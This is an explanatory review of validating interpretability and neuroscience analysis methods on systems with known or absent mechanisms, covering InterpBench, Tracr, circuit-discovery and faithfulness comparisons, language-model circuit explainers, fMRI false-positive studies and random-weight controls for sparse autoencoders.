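Many neuroscientists care less about individual connections than about a circuit's *dynamics*, the rule for how its activity changes over time. They assume that a few hidden variables, z, summarise the activity of many neurons, and that these variables follow a rule

dz/dt = f(z, u)

where u is the input from outside the circuit. Firing rates depend on z, and spikes occur at random at those rates. A method sees only the spikes and has to work out f. This is harder than parameter recovery, where researchers already know the form of the rule and need only its numbers.

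Researchers have usually tested such methods on chaotic systems from mathematics and physics. For example, *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath, 2022) simulated chaotic systems with three or ten variables, converted them into the firing rates of 10 or 100 simulated neurons, and generated random spikes from those rates. The rules governing these systems are known exactly, but the systems don't perform a task.

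In *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) argued that chaotic systems are poor stand-ins for brain circuits because brain circuits receive inputs and use them to achieve something. They trained artificial networks to perform tasks and generated spikes from the networks' internal activity. The published version, *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (2026), treats chaotic systems more favorably, as a useful complement, and adds a nearly chaotic network.

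Both versions draw on the older practice of testing methods on simulated dynamics, and neither cites the microprocessor study. Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, do cite Jonas and Kording for the idea of testing experimental tools on networks that researchers can observe completely.

The toolkit has five simulated datasets:

| Task | What the network does |
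|---|---|
| Three-bit flip-flop | Remembers the sign of the last pulse on each of three channels |
| MultiTask | Performs 15 tasks involving memory, categories and the senses |
| Random target | Moves a simulated arm with six muscles and corrects for bumps |
| Phase-coded memory | Remembers a stimulus through the timing of an oscillation |
| Chaotic delayed matching | Reports whether two successive cues match |

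The flip-flop task is the easiest to check because researchers understand how networks solve it. The network has eight stable states, one for each combination of three bits, arranged like the corners of a cube. For the arm task, Versteeg and colleagues can read the network's equations but do not yet understand its computation well. They can check whether a method recovers the dynamics, but have no agreed explanation against which to check a researcher's interpretation.

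Their scores measure different kinds of accuracy. *Rate R²* measures how well a model reproduces the true firing rates. *State R²* measures how much of the model's hidden activity a linear formula can predict from the true hidden activity, so it falls when the model contains activity that the true circuit lacks. Suppose a model has one hidden variable that copies the truth, with a variance of 9, and another with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to the true activity and does not affect the firing rates. Its Rate R² can be 1, but its State R² is (9 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.9.

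A model can make better predictions and still contain activity that the simulated network lacks. In the phase-coded memory task, the network stores which of two stimuli it saw by shifting its oscillation, with the two shifts half a cycle apart. Versteeg and colleagues fitted models of increasing size to its simulated spikes. Rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77, while State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The larger models' hidden activity suggested that the network remembered the stimulus through different levels of firing, which is the wrong mechanism. A researcher who chose the model with the highest Rate R² would have chosen a misleading one. State R² can also understate a serious mistake, since 0.92 is still a high score.

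Researchers cannot calculate either score for a real brain, so the toolkit includes substitutes. One measures how well a model predicts the spikes of held-out neurons from the neurons it was given. Another, *cycle-consistency*, measures how well the model's hidden activity can be reconstructed from its own predicted firing rates, since invented activity often has no effect on those rates. In 35 models of the flip-flop task, each substitute closely tracked the score it replaces. Testing on a known system therefore gives researchers some evidence for using the substitutes on real recordings. Cycle-consistency can still miss invented activity that changes the predicted rates very slightly.

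### Mistaking input for memory

Unknown inputs cause a more basic problem. Consider a circuit that stores one bit by keeping a single variable z near 1 or −1. Here are two possible rules:

- Cubic: dz/dt = z − z³ + u
- Linear: dz/dt = −z + u

Under the cubic rule, the circuit itself has a memory, because z stays at 1 or −1 without any input until a strong enough pulse flips it. Under the linear rule, z drifts back to 0 unless an input holds it in place, so the memory must be somewhere else. A modeller who is free to choose the input can make the linear rule fit any smooth record of z perfectly by setting u = dz/dt + z, so more recordings of z would not help to decide between the two rules.

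Versteeg and colleagues found this mistake in LFADS, a widely used method that infers a circuit's inputs and dynamics together. They fitted it to the flip-flop data several times, varying the penalty for inferring inputs that depart from an expected pattern of sparse pulses. With a weak penalty, the inferred inputs resembled the stored bits, as under the linear rule. The model's hidden activity was almost identical to the true activity, but the model had none of the eight stable states. With a stronger penalty, the inferred inputs resembled the real pulses and the stable states appeared. When the penalty was too strong, the model fitted the data poorly.

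The zebrafish study needed the sensory input for the true circuit to outperform the alternatives, but supplying the true inputs can also make a wrong model look right. In the arm task, even a simple linear model seemed to capture the network's activity, although the same type of model had failed on the much easier flip-flop task. The inputs included the position of the hand and the length of each muscle, so the model could get much of the right pattern from them without learning the network's dynamics.

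The toolkit scores inferred inputs against the true ones, which nobody has for most brain recordings, and it has no substitute for this score. The penalty that worked for the flip-flop is also unlikely to suit other data. Versteeg and colleagues think progress will probably require both experiments that disturb the circuit and simultaneous recordings from several brain areas, which could reveal some of the inputs. A brief push to the circuit would distinguish the two rules above. If the input stays the same, a large enough push leaves the cubic circuit in its other stable state, while the linear circuit returns to its original state.

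## Recovering algorithms built into transformers

When interpretability researchers build an algorithm into a network, they usually choose a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or single symbols, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position. Each layer in turn reads from this list and adds to it. Attention layers contain several heads, which move information between positions. Feed-forward layers, usually called MLPs, work on each position separately.

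Circuit discovery is the search for the attention heads, MLPs and connections that produce a given behaviour. Automated methods typically replace a component's signal, or estimate the effect of replacing it, and keep the components that affect the output most. If researchers built the algorithm into the transformer, they can check whether a method kept the components that implement it.

### From a program to weights

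*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do. Elementwise operations change the value at each position, as an MLP does. A *select* operation marks which positions each position should read from, and *aggregate* averages the values there. Together, these two operations do what an attention head does. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

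One short RASP program, frac_prevs, calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns such programs into the weights of a working transformer. It has six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
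2. List every value that each operation can produce, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. Turn each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. Assign the parts to layers, so that each part comes after those it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
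6. Write out the weight matrices.

For frac_prevs, the residual stream has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input and the other two hold the variables is_x and frac_prevs. The first MLP writes is_x, and a head in the second attention layer then averages it over the current and earlier positions. On the input x, a, c, x the network computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
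| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions the head reads | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At position 3, for example, the head gives each of the three tokens a weight of 1/3, so the result is (1 + 0 + 0) / 3. A head normally weights positions unevenly, in proportion to e raised to each position's score. Tracr makes the scores of selected positions so much higher than the rest that the others get practically no weight.

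The compiled network also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end that do nothing, because the architecture has to alternate between the two types. These layers are useful for testing a method, because reporting either one as part of the mechanism is an error.

Tracr's networks look very little like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compressed version of the residual stream. The frac_prevs network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The original network stores each number's destination by switching on one of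 several dimensions, while the compressed one seemed to store it as a single quantity. Compression made the network more realistic, but the program's labels no longer described exactly how it sorted, so it lost the certainty that had made it useful as a test. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar".

### Training a network to follow a program

Another approach is to train an ordinary network and penalise it whenever its internal values don't behave like the program's variables. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, called *interchange intervention training* (IIT). An *interchange intervention* runs a network on one input, the base, but replaces one internal value with its value on another input, the source.

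Their smallest example is a network that computes "p and q" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It has two internal values:

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.50q

The network outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. The program it should follow also has two internal variables, one that copies p and one that copies q, and the researchers want h₁ and h₂ to serve as these variables.

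When the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 0, swapping in the first internal value from the source gives different outputs in the program and the network. In the program, the copy of p becomes 1 and the copy of q stays at 1, so the output is 1. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.50, so the total is 0.95 and the output is 0. There are 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of the two variables), and the network gives the same output as the program on 26 of them (81.25%). Geiger and colleagues call this percentage the *interchange intervention accuracy*. A single training update on one of the failed swaps raised it to 100% without changing the network's answers to ordinary inputs.

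The training loss adds up the disagreements:

interchange loss = Σ Loss(P(b, V ← s), N(b, V ← s))

The sum runs over pairs of a base b and a source s. P(b, V ← s) is the program's output for b when its variable V takes the value it would have for s, and N is the network's output after the matching swap. If the loss is zero for every pair, the program correctly predicts the effect of every such swap.

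Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, pointed out a gap in this guarantee. The training only swaps components that stand for one of the program's variables, so it leaves the other components unconstrained. They illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2. Suppose it adds up the outputs of three components, which compute 3x + 2, x and −x, and that only the first of these belongs to the intended circuit. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, swapping that component gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the program. But swapping the component that computes x gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although swapping a component outside the circuit should leave the output at 5. The benchmark would therefore penalize a discovery method for correctly reporting this component as important.

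Their *strict* version of the training, SIIT, adds a penalty for this, along with one for ordinary mistakes that Geiger and colleagues had already proposed:

strictness loss = Σ Loss(y, N(b, U ← s))

behaviour loss = Σ Loss(y, N(b))

Here y is the correct output for the base, and U is a component outside the circuit. The strictness loss is zero only if swapping U never changes the answer. U can still add a constant to the output, because swapping a constant for itself has no effect.

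### How good is the ground truth?

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers trained this way. Of these, 85 follow RASP programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 taken from an existing collection. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers reported in GPT-2 for *indirect object identification*, the task of completing a sentence such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. Gupta and colleagues ran their main evaluation on 16 of the RASP models.

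In those 16 networks, the strict training limited the effect of components outside the circuit, as intended. Swapping a single outside component changed the output at most 9% of the time in the frac_prevs network and at most 4% of the time in the others. In networks trained without the strictness loss, some outside components had large effects.

Other interventions gave less reassuring results. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, setting a typical component outside the circuit to zero changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", although many researchers already consider zeros an unreliable replacement. When they replaced all the components outside the frac_prevs circuit at once with their average values, none of the network's outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original and only 84%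 stayed within 0.25, a poor match for a fraction between 0 and 1.

One likely reason is that the training swapped outside components one at a time, so two components could each compensate when the other changed. To discourage this, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the outside components together in the 69 models they added later. The labelled circuit is therefore good ground truth for testing methods that swap in one signal at a time from real inputs, but less certain for methods that use zeros or replace many components at once.

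The weights of InterpBench networks resemble those of normally trained networks. For frac_prevs, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one layer with that of a network trained normally on the same task. The KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.16 for the InterpBench network and 6.87 for Tracr's. They also used a discovery method to prune each network to different degrees and measured the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the results for InterpBench networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those for normally trained networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr's. This is good evidence that a discovery method behaves similarly on InterpBench networks and normally trained ones, but not that normal training would produce the same algorithm.

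### How discovery methods ranked in 2024

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 networks.

| Method | How it chooses a circuit |
|---|---|
| ACDC | Works backwards from the output and removes connections whose replacement has little effect |
| EAP | Estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes |
| EAP-IG | Does the same, but averages the gradients over several points |
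| Node SP | Learns which components to switch off, with a penalty for each one it keeps |
| Edge SP | Does the same for connections |

Each method has a setting that controls how many connections it keeps. Gupta and colleagues varied this setting and measured how well each method separated true connections from false ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

ACDC, EAP-IG and edge SP seem to have roughly tied, followed by node SP, with EAP clearly last. ACDC ranked highest, but it was not significantly better than EAP-IG. Edge SP came next, and a random ACDC score would beat a random edge SP score only about 54% of the time. The p-value for that difference was 0.028, while a standard correction for the ten pairwise comparisons would require a value below 0.005. ACDC's advantages over node SP (p = 0.0004) and EAP (p = 0.00006) would survive the correction.

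Even the clear differences may partly reflect how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to 100% accuracy on every swap. Small gradients could explain why EAP and SP, which rely on gradients, did badly. They can't be the full explanation, because EAP-IG also relies on gradients and did well. Still, a method could do badly on these networks for a reason that would not apply to a language model.

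Still, the benchmark settled how ACDC and node SP compare, which earlier tests could not. Those tests mainly used circuits that people had found by hand, and the two methods had seemed about equally good. Such circuits are an unreliable standard. When Gupta and colleagues checked the published name-completion circuit in GPT-2, some components outside it affected the output more than some inside it. Swapping the first MLP changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the published circuit omits it because the original researchers had not studied it.

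### Language models as circuit explainers

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can work out what each part of a circuit does once the parts have been found. They took 84 InterpBench networks and used the RASP programs to label 163 components with their roles. They left out the name-completion task because a language model might remember the published explanation.

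An agent receives the list of components in the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs, but not the program. For each component, it examines the activity, proposes a hypothesis, and tests the hypothesis by writing and running code that intervenes on the component. If the test fails, the agent can propose another hypothesis, up to three in total.

On frac_prevs, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that the first MLP's output for "x" was very different from its outputs for other tokens (a distance of about 2.65), which were nearly identical to each other (0.04 to 0.07). It hypothesised that the MLP detects "x". It then replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for a "c", which produced about 97% of the expected change in the result. The agent's explanation closely matched the label that Khan and colleagues derived from the program.

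The scores for all the networks were more mixed:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right role tag | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Described the whole task correctly | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Code ran without errors | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Khan and colleagues used two language models to grade each description and kept the lower grade. People also graded a sample of the descriptions, and their grades agreed well with the models' grades.

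The five role tags are easier to assign than they look, because two apply only to attention heads, three apply only to MLPs, and a component's name reveals which type it is. Of the 43 attention heads, 32 are "aggregators", which summarise several positions. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are "mappers", which transform each position separately. Somebody who knew only these totals could score 0.64 (104/163) by tagging every head as an aggregator and every MLP as a mapper. The agents didn't have the totals, but 0.67 is only slightly better than that score, and even 0.79 is only a moderate improvement.

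An agent can also describe the task without learning anything about the mechanism, since the examples often reveal the task. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, 31 of the tasks without their step-by-step procedure. It described 77% of the tasks correctly, the same rate as their own agent. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network. The component descriptions are the best measure of whether an agent understood the circuit, and no model scored above 0.59 on them.

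Most failures came in the testing stage. On a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses from the three strongest models nearly always followed from what they had observed, but the experiments often didn't test them properly. In a network that flags spam words, for example, one agent hypothesised that an MLP combined information from earlier tokens, but its planned experiment removed a single neuron and checked whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the neuron matters, but not whether it uses earlier tokens. In fact, it doesn't use them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but nearly half of its code failed to run.

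Khan and colleagues also tried the agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a normally trained language model. Human graders judged that Claude described 8 of the 10 components correctly and GPT-5.4 described 6. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got 1 right and 7 wrong, often because it treated a signal that correlated with the answer as a cause of it. This is only one circuit, and the researchers had to work out the reference answers themselves by intervening on the model. Still, the result is a clear reason not to choose an explainer for language models by its rank on InterpBench.

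### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Researchers studying an ordinary language model have no labelled circuit to compare with, so they usually choose between circuits by faithfulness. Geng and colleagues tested whether this picks the better one. Their main faithfulness score compares the full model's output probabilities, p, with the circuit's, q:

F = −(average over prompts of Σ p ln(p/q))

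The sum is again the KL divergence, now between two sets of answers, so F is 0 for a perfect match and negative otherwise. They replaced the signals outside the circuit with zeros, averages, or signals from another prompt (*resampling*).

Geng and colleagues judged the circuits by a second score, Q, the percentage of new prompts on which the circuit's answer matches the full model's, including the model's mistakes. For a task about completing years, Q instead measures whether the completion is valid. Q always uses resampling. They say that faithfulness has *misranked* two circuits of equal size when one has the higher F and the other has the higher Q.

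Some disagreement is unavoidable, because F depends on all the probabilities and Q only on the top answer. Here is an invented question with two possible answers:

| | Probability of A | KL divergence from the full model | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.55 | 0 | A |
| Circuit 1 | 0.45 | 0.02 | B |
| Circuit 2 | 0.90 | 0.41 | A |

Circuit 1 scores better on F, and Circuit 2 scores better on Q. F's ranking isn't obviously the wrong one, since Circuit 1 is nearly undecided, as the full model was. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but reply that what matters is how much behaviour researchers lose by trusting F.

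They ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and edge SP 30 times each on ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in ordinary language models, always requesting a circuit of the same size as the known or published one. The table gives results for pairs of circuits found by the same method, with resampling used for both scores. In misranked pairs, the circuit that F ranked higher had the lower Q, and the loss is the average difference in Q.

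| Method | Misranked, language models | Loss in Q (points) | Misranked, InterpBench | Loss in Q (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 7.2% | 0.3 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 2.5% | 0.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 8.4% | 0.3 |
| Edge SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 16.2% | 0.1 |

The rates are high, but the average losses are small, so many of the misranked pairs must have been nearly tied. Geng and colleagues calculated Q from 100 prompts, each with three sets of replacement signals, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a single changed answer changes Q by a third of a point. F and Q also came from different prompts, so chance would have reversed the order of some nearly tied pairs even if the two scores measured the same thing.

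Chance doesn't explain the larger reversals. Geng and colleagues compared their altered versions of the known InterpBench circuits with each other, instead of comparing circuits that a method had found. Under resampling, F misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs, depending on the network. Of the 4,787 misranked pairs, 1,138 had a loss of at least 5 points. Using zeros instead of resampling raised the misranking rate for ACDC's InterpBench circuits from 8.4% to 51.9%, so choosing the circuit with the lower F would have been right at least as often.

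### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues blame the replaced signals. A circuit's parts still receive input from the rest of the model, and when a researcher replaces that input, the circuit's parts may behave in ways they never would in the intact model. A circuit can then score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. The finch experiments Hu and colleagues described have the same problem, because suddenly silencing one brain region disturbed the regions that depended on it.

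To test this explanation, they took 100 misranked pairs, half from language models and half from InterpBench. Every pair had a loss in Q of at least half a point, and F ranked the worse circuit higher on two separate sets of prompts. They then restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits and recalculated F. In 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, made F rank the circuit with the higher Q first on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, they needed to restore only about 5% of the available groups of connections, typically the outside inputs to a single component.

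This is fairly strong evidence that the replaced signals contribute to misranking. But the number 96 probably overstates how complete the explanation is, because the search could try up to 50 random sets of signals for each pair and needed only one to work. Checking each success on new prompts guards against flukes, but a search this flexible might also turn some correct rankings into wrong ones. Geng and colleagues point out that restoring signals is not a better way to score circuits, because the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not have computed itself.

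### What Q cannot show

Q measures behaviour, as F does, so a circuit can score 100% without being the real mechanism. Geng and colleagues say so, and their InterpBench results demonstrate it. The known circuits matched the full network's answers between 97.3% and 100% of the time. EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average than the known circuit on nine of the ten networks, and on the tenth both scored 100%. EAP-IG returned at least 25 different circuits for each network, at most one of which can be identical to the known circuit. If Q measured how close a circuit is to the true mechanism, no circuit could score higher than the known one.

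The way the researchers represented the known circuits may be part of the explanation. InterpBench labels components, but the discovery methods in this test select connections. Geng and colleagues converted the labels by keeping every outgoing connection of each labelled component, which reproduced the labelled circuit's outputs exactly. In one network, this turned 30 listed connections into 587. Many of the extra connections probably have little effect, so a method could replace some of them with other connections and match the network slightly better, while still keeping the important parts.

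In the language models, even the published circuits sometimes reproduce the model's behavior poorly. The circuit for completing Python documentation matched the model's answers only 34% of the time under resampling. Without a built-in algorithm to compare against, nobody can tell whether a circuit that scores 37% is closer to the truth or mostly wrong in a different way.

For these reasons, InterpBench is more useful for scoring methods by the components they find than by how well their circuits behave. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of connections scored methods this way, and its results can disagree with Q. The comparison is limited because it treats the labelled circuit as the only right answer, when several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well.

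### Comparing two circuits

Scoring a method by the components it finds requires a measure of how similar two circuits are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, showed how much the measured similarity can depend on details that papers often leave out. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs. They knew the rules of the proofs but not how the networks had learned to apply them, so they could not judge whether a circuit was correct. They could, however, keep the networks and tasks fixed and change only how they compared the circuits.

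In their main comparison, one network had all its weights and the other had 75% of them fixed at zero. For each network they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit, then calculated the overlap between the lists:

overlap = heads on both lists / heads on either list

If two lists of ten share eight heads, the overlap is 8/12, or about 0.67. The two networks had an average overlap of 0.666 on proofs that both got right, which suggests that they relied on mostly the same heads.

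Most of that overlap came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the software chose among them by their position in the network. It used the same order for both networks, so it kept choosing the same heads. If all 1,024 heads were tied, it would pick the same ten in both networks and report an overlap of 1. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or the scores, the overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028, or roughly half a shared head per pair of lists.

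They also compared groups of connections, sorted by layer, type of component and whether simpler proofs used the same parts. The overlap was 0.163, but random lists that favoured high-scoring groups had an overlap of 0.155. When they extracted a circuit twice from the same network, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, but random circuits of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77, so an overlap means very little without the figure for random circuits.

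A circuit can contain parts that matter for a specific behaviour even when the evidence that another network shares them is weak. Some of the proofs needed one rule and others combined several. Sheng and Fu removed the parts of the circuit for combined proofs that were missing from the circuits for the individual rules. In the sparse network, after further training with reinforcement learning, this cut accuracy on the five types of combined proof from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%. Accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

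Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report:

- which type of circuit they extracted, and by what rule and threshold
- how they scored the parts and broke ties
- whether they treated an attention head as one part or split it into several
- whether they compared heads, connections or something coarser
- the result for random circuits, and any other negative controls

The other tests suggest a few additions. Researchers should compare circuits of the same size, as Geng and colleagues did, because a larger circuit can reproduce more behaviour simply by keeping more of the network. They should also report what they replaced missing signals with, since changing from resampling to zeros can reverse a ranking. If they convert a known circuit from components to connections, they should check that its outputs stay the same. Geng and colleagues did this and left out one InterpBench task because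 they could not get its converted circuit to pass.

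## Controls with no mechanism to find

Researchers need to test analysis methods on systems with no mechanism to find, as well as on systems with a known one, to catch methods that find mechanisms where there are none. A useless circuit-discovery method that called every component important would still find every part of every algorithm built into a transformer.

A method's false-alarm rate is the proportion of systems with no mechanism to find in which it still reports a finding. Researchers estimate it by running the method on such systems, called negative controls, and counting the false alarms. They need many controls because a method with a true rate of 14% still has about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 20 controls. With 1,000 controls, a method with a true rate of 5% will usually have a measured rate between 3.6% and 6.4%.

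### The salmon's 8,064 tests

Functional MRI (fMRI) divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and a standard analysis tests each voxel separately. If every test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent tests is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 8,064 tests, that is 99.97%.

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) reports that 16 of the 8,064 voxels in the dead salmon's scan seemed to respond to the photographs. Chance alone should produce about eight if voxels were independent. But the researchers had blurred the images slightly, as is usual, which made the signals in neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, so false positives came in clumps.

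They then tried two corrections for the number of tests. One limits the *familywise error rate*, the probability of any false positive in the whole image. The other limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the reported voxels. Neither left any significant voxels, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%. Every major software package offered such corrections, but Bennett and colleagues reported in their full article, which has the same title, that only 60% to 75% of the fMRI studies in five journals in 2008 had used one.

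Testing a method on one dead salmon can show that it produces false alarms, but not how often. A corrected analysis with a familywise error rate of 50% would still find no activity in half of all dead salmon.

### Resting brains and pretended tasks

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, measured the rate of false alarms on real brain scans. They took public scans of 396 healthy volunteers at rest and analysed them as though the volunteers had been doing a task, such as 10 seconds of activity followed by 10 seconds of rest. In one set of analyses, they drew two random groups of ten and looked for a difference between them. There was no true difference, so any significant result was a false alarm. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings in the three most common software packages. The final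 version, *Cluster failure* (2016), reports 3 million analyses.

Many fMRI studies look for clusters instead of single voxels. The software keeps the voxels that pass a first threshold, then reports any group of neighbours too large to be likely by chance. With the usual correction, 5% of analyses should contain a false positive.

| Method | Analyses with at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| Single voxels, corrected | Often below 5% |
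| Clusters, strict first threshold (p = 0.001) | Mostly above 5% |
| Clusters, lenient first threshold (p = 0.01) | Up to 60% |
| Clusters of at least 80 mm³ at p = 0.001, no formal correction | 50–90% with nearly all the software |
| Permutation test | About 5%, with some exceptions |

The salmon's main cluster measured 81 mm³ at p < 0.001, so by volume it would have passed the informal rule in the fourth row.

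The trouble with clusters came mainly from the standard theory's assumption that the similarity in noise between two voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so chance produces larger clusters than the theory allows for. A permutation test avoids this assumption by shuffling the group labels many times and measuring how large the clusters get. Demanding stronger significance didn't help much. In *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018), tightening the error limit from 5% to 1% in one package should have cut false alarms to a fifth, but 69% of them remained.

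Critics replied that resting brains are not a true blank. Volunteers might all have done something at the same point in the scan, and the analysis could have picked that up because every volunteer had the same pretended task timing. Eklund and colleagues therefore gave each person a different random timing, and the error rates stayed as high. But the critics had a point about tests for activity in a single group, where even the permutation test gave too many false positives, especially in scans from Oulu. Much of the Oulu signal was real and shared by many volunteers, but it lay along a large vein at the top of the brain and did not come from neurons doing a task. Comparing two groups cancels it out. In the single-group test, the rate came down to 5% only after the researchers cleaned the data with software retrained on the Oulu scans and counted both increases and decreases.

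### The correction to the paper's claims

*Cluster failure* originally implied that its results cast doubt on all of the roughly 40,000 published fMRI studies, and the press repeated the number. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016), Nichols regretted the implication and made a rough estimate of how many papers were affected. Of 40,000 papers, about 80% contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those used the lenient threshold, which leaves roughly 3,500. The journal at first declined a correction, then agreed to one that limited the claim to "a number of fMRI studies" and weakly significant results. The same estimate suggested that 13,000 papers had not corrected for multiple tests at all, which is arguably the bigger problem.

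Even for the affected papers, a 70% chance of at least one false positive does not mean that 70% of positives are false, as Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) pointed out. If every study found nine real clusters and 70% of studies also found one false cluster, only about 7% of all clusters would be false.

The team behind AFNI, one of the three packages, called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), because the conclusions focused on the highest false positive rates when typical rates were much lower. This is a fair criticism of the headlines but a less convincing defence of the software, since even the strict threshold usually missed its 5% target.

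### Networks with random weights

Interpretability researchers can make a negative control by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 to test saliency maps, and many of the maps barely changed. More recent work has applied the same control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split a network's activity into thousands of features.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions. In one, they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. They also ran the trained model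 with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

To score a feature, a language model wrote a description of the text that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with noise at the input scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, so the measure can sometimes distinguish the two.

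The features of the trained and random models differed in how widely they spread over the vocabulary, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A feature that responds only to "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In the random models, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Entropy can't replace the other scores, though, because it was also high for the model with noise at the input, where there was no sensible concept to find.

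### Random parts in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the SAE rather than the language model. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the network's activity. They fixed one or the other at random values and trained the rest. If the usual scores reflect learned features, these SAEs should score much worse than fully trained ones.

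| Score on Gemma-2-2B | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activity reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept from one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Success at editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Each row compares versions of the same SAE design, though designs and settings differ between rows. Concept detection clearly fails the test. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will track a concept by chance, much as some of the salmon's voxels tracked the photographs. The other two scores do fall when part of the SAE is random.

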